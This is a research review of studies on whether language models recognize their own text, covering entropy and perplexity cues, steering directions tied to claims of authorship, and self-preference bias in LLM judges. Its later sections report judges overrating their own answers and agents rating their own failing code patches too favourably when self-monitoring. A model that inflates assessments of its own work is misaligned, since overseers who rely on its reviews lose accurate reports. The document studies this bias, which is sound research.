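On normalized code, GPT-5's apparent ability to recognize its own solutions and DeepSeek's apparent inability both disappeared. Claude Haiku stayed below chance because it still tended to pick the longer solution, which was usually GPT-5's. Ten of the twelve results, including those from tests with a named author, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. But most tests had only a little over 200 pairs, so they could have missed an effect of several points. The solutions were also short, averaging 7 to 20 lines on the main benchmark, and GPT-5 was the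 only flagship model among the five.

Barkhordar and Thapa also told a model the names of two authors and asked which solution a certain one had written. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex picked out Claude Opus 4.6's code only 7.8 percent of the time when the other author was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A score that far below chance means that the model could tell the two styles apart but attached the wrong names to them. It attributed the solutions with docstrings to Claude. That would have been right for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote docstrings in 98 percent of its solutions, but Opus wrote them in only 7 of 257. The researchers suggest that the model either had a stereotype of how Claude writes or believed that the more polished code must come from the stronger model, but they can't tell which from their data.

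### Why the findings disagree

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed by running the same set of models through many versions of the test. They used up to 21 models and 250 prompts covering summarization, open-ended conversation, safety questions and coding. Accuracy varied widely with the set-up, so they consider each earlier study correct for the test it used.

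Models were better at picking out their own text when shown a pair of texts than when shown a single text, as in the work of Panickssery and colleagues. They also did better when the candidate texts were in a user message than when each was in an assistant turn. Putting both texts in assistant turns labels them both as the model's own, although one is not. Some models treat that label as proof of authorship, which may be why this layout is harder.

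How well models recognize their own text also depends on the kind of text. Most of the reasoning models that St. Amand and colleagues tested did best on safety questions. An older experiment that Panickssery and colleagues cite used pairs of ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 scored below 50 percent on the fables and did worse than GPT-3.5, although it did better than GPT-3.5 on news summaries.

How well a model picks out its own text depends heavily on who wrote the other text. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's strength by its Elo score on the Arena leaderboard, which is computed from people's votes between pairs of answers. Models scored almost perfectly against much weaker authors and below chance against stronger ones. When shown pairs of texts, the models that most often recognized their own also most often rated it as better, and one rate predicted 61 to 89 percent of the variation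 in the other, depending on the area. A study will therefore find recognition if it mostly sets strong models against weak ones, but not if it includes many stronger rivals.

Quality does not fully explain the results of St. Amand and colleagues. When they estimated accuracy against a model with the same Elo score, 21 of 23 model configurations were above 50 percent for pairs in a user message, and for 17 of these the whole 95 percent confidence interval was above 50. This is the best evidence that some models not trained for the task recognize their own text, beyond picking the better one. But models with equal ratings can still differ in length and formatting, and Barkhordar and Thapa found that cues like these explained nearly all of the apparent recognition on code. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, some models still beat chance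 in some versions of the test, but too few samples remained for a firm conclusion.

Length has also produced false positives in tests on prose. St. Amand and colleagues describe an experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery in which Llama 3 8B could tell its own text from that of comparable models, but did worse when the texts were similar in length.

Small choices in wording can change a result. When Barkhordar and Thapa paraphrased their pairwise question, accuracies moved by up to ten points but stayed below chance. An early version of their named-author prompt listed the names in the same order as the solutions, and most models scored 86 to 99 percent by following the order. Prompts also differ in what they tell the model about the mix of texts. St. Amand and colleagues told it that half were its own. Bai and colleagues did not state the mix in their main test, but adding the hint that one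 of the ten models had written the text made little difference.

### Training a model to recognize its own text

Models that recognize their own text poorly can learn to do it well. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries, each labeled to show which one the model had written. After 500 examples, both models scored above 90 percent, and training on one of the two news datasets also improved recognition on the other. The training also made the models more confident in their choices and made them favor their own summaries more when judging quality.

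St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3.0 30B on sets of 100 texts, half of them the model's own, to see whether skill at recognizing their own text carries over to tests that differ from the training. It generally did. Models trained on one layout improved on the others, although the size of the gain varied by model.

Because the researcher supplies the answers in such training, a model may learn only which style to label as its own. Another model could learn the same thing from the same examples, so high accuracy afterward doesn't show self-knowledge. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier that counts short runs of characters, and on normalized code it still picked out the right author in 93 to 96 percent of the pairs involving GPT-5. None of the models tested without such training exceeded 58 percent on those pairs. The text contained enough information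 to identify the author, but the models didn't use it when simply asked.

A model's internal states also carry information about authorship. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on states recorded while models read summaries of 8,192 news articles. The classifier separated the model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short, and worked about equally well at nearly every layer. Because the comparison was with human writers, the signal may show only that a machine wrote the text, not which machine.

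## Which features of a text the recognition rests on

Length, docstrings and polish explain much of models' success at picking out their own unlabeled text in the tests on prose and code. Another possible cue is how well the model predicts the text. A language model computes next-token probabilities when it reads as well as when it writes, so a close fit between a text and those probabilities could indicate that the model wrote it. Researchers measure this fit with three quantities.

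### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

The surprise of a token w is

S = −log p(w)

where p(w) is the probability the model gave the token before it arrived. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The term is technical, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns against reading a human feeling into it.

Entropy is the average surprise to expect from the next token, before it is known:

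H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Suppose a model gives "miso" a probability of 0.9 and "kimchi" and "tofu" 0.05 each. The surprise is 0.11 nats if miso comes next and 3.00 if kimchi or tofu does. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.39 nats. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before the next token arrived, so it is the same whichever token comes.

Perplexity turns the average surprise over a text of N tokens into a single score:

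PPL = exp((1/N) Σ_t S_t)

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens.

A model tends to assign high probability to its own text because it draws the tokens from the same probabilities it later uses to score them. The table shows this for the example model, which reads many choices among the three foods made by different writers.

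| Writer | How often the writer picks miso, kimchi, tofu | Average surprise to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| A writer with other habits | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| A writer who always picks miso | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.11 | 1.1 |

Another writer's text can be more predictable to a model than the model's own, so high predictability doesn't prove authorship. The same is true of famous passages the model has memorized. The probability of each token also depends on all the text before it, so a summary that is easy to predict after the article may be hard to predict without it.

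### Lower uncertainty when reading its own replies

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of authorship in models' next-token predictions, without asking the models about it. They gave models a text and computed the entropy of the prediction at each position. If a model's predictions are more certain on its own text than on other models' text, they call this implicit recognition.

In one study, researchers simulated conversations on 30 topics, with a small Qwen model as the user and each of five chat-trained models as the assistant. Entropy was much lower in assistant turns than in user turns. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. That comparison changes the role, the writer and the kind of text at once, so they needed a more controlled one.

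In the next experiment, Llama read its own answers to the same 20 questions and those of four other chat-trained models, from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. The researchers placed the answers in an assistant turn, in a user turn, or in plain text without role markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn, so both the writer and the role affect entropy.

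To check whether Llama's answers were the easiest for any model to predict, Asvin G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's answers in the assistant format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's answers were not the easiest for all five to predict.

The effect grows with model size, from essentially zero in models with about 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depends on the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey could follow the change through this training because the Allen Institute's OLMo-3 32B is available at each stage. The table compares OLMo's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on other models' text.

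| Training completed | Assistant turn | User turn | No role markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No real difference | No real difference | No real difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example replies | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Then direct preference optimization, on pairs of better and worse replies | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, by more | Lower, by more | Lower, by more |

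The first two training methods use replies collected in advance, so a model can develop the effect without training on its own new output. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and do not have a full explanation. They suspect that it matters how developers select the training replies, or that training covers only assistant turns.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

One possible mechanism is that a model becomes more certain after unsurprising tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by taking a fixed text, noting the entropy H of the next prediction, and then appending one token. They tried 20 tokens for each text, from the most likely to quite unlikely ones, and recorded the new entropy H′ each time. The results fit a straight line:

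(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which measures how far the token's surprise was above or below expectation. In the food example, it is about −0.7 for miso and 6.6 for kimchi. Over many tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, it averages zero.

The slope a was similar in three conditions: the chat-trained Llama at the start of a reply, the same model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. In all three, unexpected tokens made the next prediction less certain and expected ones made it more certain. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat condition, so entropy fell there even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. However, the researchers measured the chat condition only at the start of a reply, where words are harder to predict than later ones. This, rather than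 the chat format, may account for part of the fall.

One experiment tested whether surprise causes the change by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal states while it runs. Steering Llama toward the internal states that go with low surprise reduced the entropy of its predictions, and steering it toward those that go with high surprise raised it. Llama's internal states also contain a representation of its own entropy, but steering along that representation over a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat text and 0.06 in web text.

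The base model already has part of this mechanism. It represents surprise internally, its certainty responds to surprise with about the same slope as the chat model's, and its entropy falls as it generates text at a low temperature. But it lacks the extra fall in entropy at the start of an assistant reply, and it responds to the chat model's answers in much the same way as to other models' answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident in assistant turns, so its replies contain more unsurprising tokens, which make it more confident still.

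If that is right, the lower entropy needs no representation of authorship, because a model would be more certain whenever it continues the kind of text its training favored, whoever wrote it. Another experiment suggests that the internal difference goes beyond lower entropy. The researchers compared Llama's internal states in conversations containing its own replies with its states in conversations where a small Qwen model had written the assistant turns. The directions that encoded surprise and entropy in one case were nearly unrelated to those in the other, even though the chat format was the same. But the Qwen model was much weaker, so this comparison can't separate the effect of different authorship from the effect of lower quality. All the models were also well behind the frontier in 2026, and the prompts were simple questions rather than long agent sessions.

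### Recognition of a character

A model can write in many voices, so its text need not have a single style. Asvin G. and Lindsey used system prompts to make all five models act as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They then had Llama write as one of eight characters and read as the same character or a different one. Entropy was lower when the characters matched, and lowest when Llama both wrote and read as its default assistant. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern.

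In a follow-up study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether it had written one-sentence news summaries. The default assistant gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. For summaries the model had written in character, the probability ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate. The same weights had produced the pirate's summaries, so by the usual definition the model was wrong to reject them. Its answers seem to depend on whether the text sounds like the assistant.

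G. extended this to 22 characters, each judging the summaries of all the others. When the default assistant is the judge, a single quantity predicts its answers well:

ΔH = H_assistant(text) − H_author(text)

The model's entropy on a summary can differ between when it reads as the assistant and when it reads as the character that wrote the summary. The larger the difference, the less often the assistant claimed to have written it (a correlation of −0.81).

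The same formula fails when a distinctive character such as the pirate is the judge. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For such characters, the best predictor is how much lower the entropy is when the model reads as the judging character than when it reads as the assistant. G. also tried other characters as the baseline, and the assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive judges.

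G. proposes that the model compares two explanations, that its current character wrote the text or that the assistant did, and chooses the one that predicts the text better. G. calls this speculative because the evidence is correlational. The resulting rule predicted the model's answers only moderately well for characters left out of the fitting (correlation of 0.47).

Low entropy alone isn't enough for Llama to identify a text as its own. It predicts well-known memorized passages, such as lines from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, with very little uncertainty, yet almost never attributes them to itself.

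### A direction for claims of authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had already found that a text's predictability is a poor guide to a model's answers. Their paper, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a small chat model with its base version. They showed each model one of its own texts and one by a person, in separate prompts, and counted how often it gave "Yes, I wrote this" a higher probability for its own text. Guessing would score 50 percent. The last column of the table shows how often the chat model's own text had the lower perplexity (was more predictable), which is roughly the score it could have got from perplexity alone.

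| Texts | Chat model | Base model | Own text has lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The chat model beat chance on three of the four sets but did worse than the perplexity rule on three of them. In the pairwise version of the test, its choices correlated with perplexity at no more than 0.16, usually in the wrong direction.

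The base model stayed at chance even though it responded to the task, which suggests that the cause was not simply a lack of training in answering questions. On two sets of untrimmed texts, where the two authors wrote at different lengths, it used length as a cue but wrongly guessed that the shorter text was its own, while the chat model correctly guessed the longer one. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned during its later training what its own output looks like.

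They then looked for the internal basis of its answers. From 290 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly, they took the average difference between its internal states for its own text and for human text. They removed the components tied to particular answer words such as "Yes" or "Me". What remained is a direction in the internal states, and at layer 16 of 32 it had strong effects:

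- Adding it made the model claim essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model reject every text, whoever the author was.
- Removing it from the model's states cut claims of authorship from about half of the texts to under 30 percent.
- Adding it only to the tokens of a text, and not where the model gives its answer, made the model more likely to claim that text, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This worked in the pairwise test too.

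Adding the direction at that layer had no effect on answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, and subtracting it had a modest effect, so the direction doesn't represent a general tendency to agree. Steering with it also worked in free conversation. When shown a news item about election lawsuits, the unsteered model attributed it to a journalist, while the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

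The texts that most activate the direction are cheerful and conversational, and the texts that least activate it are hostile or technical. This roughly matches the difference between what developers train a chat model to write and what they train it to avoid. People wrote all the comparison texts, so the direction may represent "sounds like a chat assistant" as much as "sounds like this model". The drop in accuracy on texts of equal length fits this, because it was largest in comparisons with other chat models.

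Predictability influences the answers of the larger Llama model. G. steered the model's internal states along the main direction in which they vary with the entropy of the next prediction. At one extreme, the model claimed to have written nearly all of 40 summaries, 20 of its own and 20 by humans, and at the other it rejected nearly all of them. The effect came mostly from steering the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, the model claimed fewer summaries whichever way it was steered. No single measure of entropy or surprise that G. read from the internal states correlated with the answers at 0.7 or more, and G. concludes that several cues contribute.

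This finding seems to conflict with Asvin G. and Lindsey's cache experiment, in which the model's judgment of whether its reply had begun with a prefill did not depend on its representations of surprise and entropy. But in the cache experiment the model judges a reply in the current conversation, which it can compare with the request, whereas here it judges a summary it sees for the first time. Models may have more than one way to judge authorship.

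### What a classifier can read from the internal states

Researchers can also study recognition without using the model's answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder) applies a linear classifier to the model's internal states, averaged over a summary, and compares it with perplexity at telling the model's summaries from human ones. The scores below are the probability, in percent, that the method ranks a random summary by the model above a random human one, so guessing would score 50.

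| Model | Classifier, article shown | Perplexity, article shown | Classifier, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 99.7 | 99.99 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

With the article and instructions in the context, perplexity was nearly as good as the classifier. Without them it was useless, probably because the names and events in a summary are hard to predict whoever wrote it. Ministral even assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own, and the researchers suspect that some of the human summaries were in its training data.

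The classifier doesn't seem to rely on superficial features. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers removed punctuation and capital letters and kept only pairs of similar length. A classifier trained on one news topic also worked on the others.

The classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's states and its own summaries labeled 98.0 percent of texts correctly when the machine author was Llama-3.1-8B itself and 98.7 percent when it was Ministral, so it does not detect one particular author. For the classifier trained on Ministral's states, accuracy fell from 99.9 percent on Ministral's text to about 80 percent on text by the two larger Llama models, so part of its signal was specific to Ministral. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses nearly the same technique, training linear classifiers on a model's internal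 states, to detect machine-written text in general rather than a model's own. St. Amand and colleagues mention one reason why a model might separate itself from people but not from other models. Developers use similar training data, architectures and objectives, so their models write alike.

Ardoin and colleagues also showed that a text can carry a trace of the internal states that produced it. They steered a model along a random direction while it wrote, and when the unsteered model read the text, its internal states shifted in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, a simple comparison of directions identified which of two steering directions had shaped a text 84.6 percent of the time, and a trained classifier did so 99.1 percent of the time. The signal partly transferred between the base and chat versions of Llama, but a classifier trained on Llama fell to near chance on text written by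 a steered Ministral. The researchers planted this trace and knew what to look for, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary text carries a comparable trace that the model could use unaided.

### Having the information and using it

The classifier results are evidence that a model's internal states contain information about authorship, but not that the model can use this information when asked, because a classifier learns from labeled examples and the model has to answer without them. Papers in this area often treat these two claims as one.

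The gap between the two can be very large. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked Llama 3 8B about one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, it ranked its own text above the human one 61 percent of the time. On similar summaries, the classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states ranked the model's text above the human one more than 99 percent of the time. The two scores measure almost the same thing, although the model versions and the details of the texts differ.

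In the early layers of the base model studied by Ackerman and Panickssery, the model's own text activated the authorship direction more than human text did, as in the chat model. But the strength of this activation correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and only weakly (between 0.11 and 0.14 for its own texts). Removing the direction did not change the base model's answers. Later training seems to have linked an existing signal to the statement "I wrote this".

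Poor answers are therefore weak evidence about what a model's internal states contain. Bai and colleagues found that models named the right author no more often than chance, but they measured only what the models could report in that format.

### Familiarity without memory

Even a model that uses the information well would not remember writing the text, since its weights hold no record of a particular run. The signals in these experiments measure how well a text matches the model's predictions or the style that its training favored. In AwarenessBench, Li, Xu and colleagues accordingly call the task "amnesic authorship attribution".

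In G.'s results, Llama's judgments followed resemblance rather than memory of writing. The chat model identified summaries by its base version as its own about as confidently as summaries it had written itself. It also judged that summaries it had written at a temperature of 2.5 or more, where chance dominates the choice of words, were not its own. If it had relied on a memory of writing, it would have rejected the first group and accepted the second.

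G. found evidence that Llama's recognition of its own text shares features with its recognition of famous authors, whose prose people can recognize without having written it.

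## How models judge text and actions of their own

A model that processes its own text differently from other text may also rate it differently, even when nobody asks who wrote it. This matters because developers use language models to rank chatbots and to grade answers during training. A model that overrates its own text when judging inflates its own benchmark scores, and in training it pushes the next model toward its own habits.

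A model shows self-preference when it rates its own text above equally good text from others. Researchers distinguish this from self-attribution bias, in which a model judges the same action more favorably when it is presented as the model's own. Neither effect proves that the model recognizes its own output, because a model can favor its own text for other reasons.

### Why raw win rates mislead

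The simplest test of self-preference gives a judge pairs of answers, one its own and one another model's, and counts how often it picks its own. But a strong model should usually pick its own answer over a weak model's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer really is than the other answer, b is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and σ converts a number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. An unbiased judge whose answer is clearly better (δ = 2, b = 0) and a biased judge whose answer is only as good as the other one (δ = 0, b = 2) both pick their own answer 88 percent of the time.

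Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would have given:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Chen and colleagues estimate the second term with gold labels, which are verdicts from judges that wrote neither answer, in this case GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. The gold judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so by their standard Qwen underrated itself, even though it looks slightly biased when compared only with Llama. The gold labels are imperfect, since the gold judges agreed with people on only 74 of the 100 pairs that Chen and colleagues checked.

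Panickssery and colleagues had no gold labels, so they had two models judge pairs of summaries, one from each model, and added up how often each preferred its own. If one model prefers its own summary in 70 percent of pairs and the other does in 60 percent, the rates add up to 130 percent, so in at least 30 percent of pairs both prefer their own and one of them must be wrong. The rates they measured did add up to more than 100 percent, which is evidence of misjudgment but not of its cause.

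*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers instead of gold judges. It measured bias as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time when people preferred its answer and 42.5 percent when they preferred the other, for a bias of 0.52, the largest among eight models. Three of the eight had slightly negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

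Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, kept only pairs of answers of about equal quality. Versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair qualified if the two answers' average scores differed by at most 0.25. The researchers counted how often a judge picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline computed without the judge's answers, to remove the effect of its general preferences. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8 percent of the time.

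### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. In their fine-tuning experiments, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated at 0.41 with its confidence that the summary was better, measured across individual pairs of summaries.

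The link could run the other way if fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries that were then easier to recognize. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by having judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned and original versions. The average preference for the fine-tuned version was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference, so better writing doesn't explain the result.

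Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relationship in these models, which the researchers count as evidence for their hypothesis that recognition causes preference. But a third factor that affected both scores could produce the same result. For example, a model that becomes more confident in all its choices would score further from the middle on both questions. The researchers describe their evidence as initial and say that proving causation would require tools for inspecting models that did not yet exist.

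Wataoka and colleagues proposed a rival explanation based on perplexity. A model's own text is usually predictable to it (low in perplexity), so a judge that favors predictable text, whoever wrote it, will favor its own on average, even without recognizing it.

To test this, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and counted how often each judge picked the first answer. Most of the six judges favored the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose similarly in both groups, which suggests that authorship had little further effect on their choices.

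The main weakness of this test is that it left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI does not release its perplexity values. The remaining judges were small open models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models, which also favored predictable answers more than people did, but people had never voted on those models' own answers. In the GPT-4 examples that the researchers read closely, GPT-4 and people disagreed about style. For example, when asked to list blue items, GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving its list. It preferred this answer to a plain list that people liked better.

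There is also evidence that judges have strong preferences that perplexity doesn't explain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges that compare answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Even when the difference was the same, the judge tended to prefer English to Chinese. The experiment did not test judges on their own text.

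Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair to be "attractive" or humorous, which changed the wording much more than the content. After the attractive rewrite, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. The scores for two Qwen models fell less after the humorous rewrite. Style therefore accounts for part of the bias, but the result can't separate recognition from familiarity, because a rewrite makes an answer both harder to recognize and less predictable.

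### What survives stricter controls

Even with gold labels, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can look biased, because it picks its own answer about half of the time, even when that answer is worse. If gold judges gave a weak model's answers 8 percent of the wins, that model could score 42 percent on the DBG measure by choosing at random. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in its series, scored 41.7 percent, while the 14B version scored 2.1 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the smaller ones may only have been worse at judging.

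Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They take the cases in which a judge's answer is worse than a reference answer, and record the probability s that the judge gives to its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with one by another model that also lost to the reference, and ask again:

Δ = s(own answer, reference) − s(substitute, reference)

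A judge that is merely unsure will overrate both losing answers equally, so Δ will be about zero. Only a positive Δ suggests an effect specific to the judge's own answer. The table gives seven examples from the paper's reproductions of earlier experiments.

| Judge and task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Difference from the substitute (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
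| GPT-3.5, one-sentence news summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |

Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44 percent showed no bias or a negative one. The GPT results come from the kind of summary that Panickssery and colleagues used when they first linked self-preference to self-recognition. Both judges gave more credit to another model's losing summary than to one of their own.

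Some judges, mostly larger ones, kept a clear preference for their own answers. The figure for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics rests on only 20 questions, but the model's preference also persisted on general knowledge and code. This doesn't establish that the judges recognize their own answers. The control matches answers by whether they lost, not by how predictable they are to the judge, so familiarity could account for the remaining preference. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that it could come from other flaws in the experiments.

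Yang and colleagues likewise found that, across 20 models, greater capability was often unrelated to bias or went with higher bias. They excluded any judge that picked the clearly better answer in fewer than 80 percent of easy cases, which kept out judges that guess.

Programs allow a stricter check of self-preference, because tests can settle whether a program is right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether a program would pass each of its tests. They measured how often a judge said that a program would pass a test it failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.15 for GPT-5.

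GPT-5's ratio is the largest effect in any of these studies, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. It seldom accepted other models' faulty code, so even a modest error rate on its own code produces a high ratio. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program is also likely to misread it when checking the program, which would make it a poor reviewer of its own work even without favoritism. On simple, checkable instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

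Similar doubts apply to medical answers. Every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even after corrections for position and for how generously each judge scored. Because the judges ranked the same answer, differences in quality can't explain the gap. But a model's answer expresses its opinion of the right treatment, and a judge that still holds that opinion will rank the answer highly.

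*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style by having models choose instead of write. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly selected 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7, with the source hidden. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

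Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 did so by more than one point. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. On originality, models rated their own selections slightly lower than others'.

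In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the preference from inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used gold labels from three other models to divide Llama's votes for itself into justified and unjustified ones. They then steered Llama with two vectors (lists of numbers), one computed from the average difference between biased and unbiased cases and the other found by numerical optimization. The table gives the share of votes that each method changed. An ideal method would change every vote in the first column and none in the other two.

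| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the bias in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Further training on labeled examples | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Average-difference vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The average-difference vector reversed nearly all of Llama's votes for its own summaries, justified or not, so it seems to bias the judge against them rather than make it fairer. Llama's internal states must therefore differ in some usable way between the two sets of summaries, but the difference could be one of style or predictability. The evidence covers only one judge and one kind of text.

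### The same action in the model's own turn

In all these experiments, the judge compares different texts, so their quality and familiarity can affect its judgments. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and changed where it appears in the conversation. They studied self-monitoring, in which an agent checks its own work, for example when a coding agent reviews a change before submitting it.

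They compared three formats:

- In a fresh context, a user message in a new conversation contains the action and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the action stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within one reply.

The last two imply that the action is the model's own, without stating it. Khullar and colleagues also varied the action's actual source. They compared the model's own (on-policy) actions with fixed off-policy actions that came from another model or a person and were prefilled into the assistant turn.

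The paper counts ten models but lists eleven: three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, two gpt-oss models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5. The main task used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The models wrote patches (changes to the code) for issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked.

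The table gives the accuracy of these ratings as AUROC, the probability that a patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than one that fails.

| Format | Place of the patch | AUROC, model's own patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | User message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | Same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

In a fresh context, the judge rated a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 comparison out of 100. In the same turn, it did so in about 11 out of 100. This was mainly because its ratings rose more for failing patches than for good ones, so a reviewer with this bias is least reliable on failing patches.

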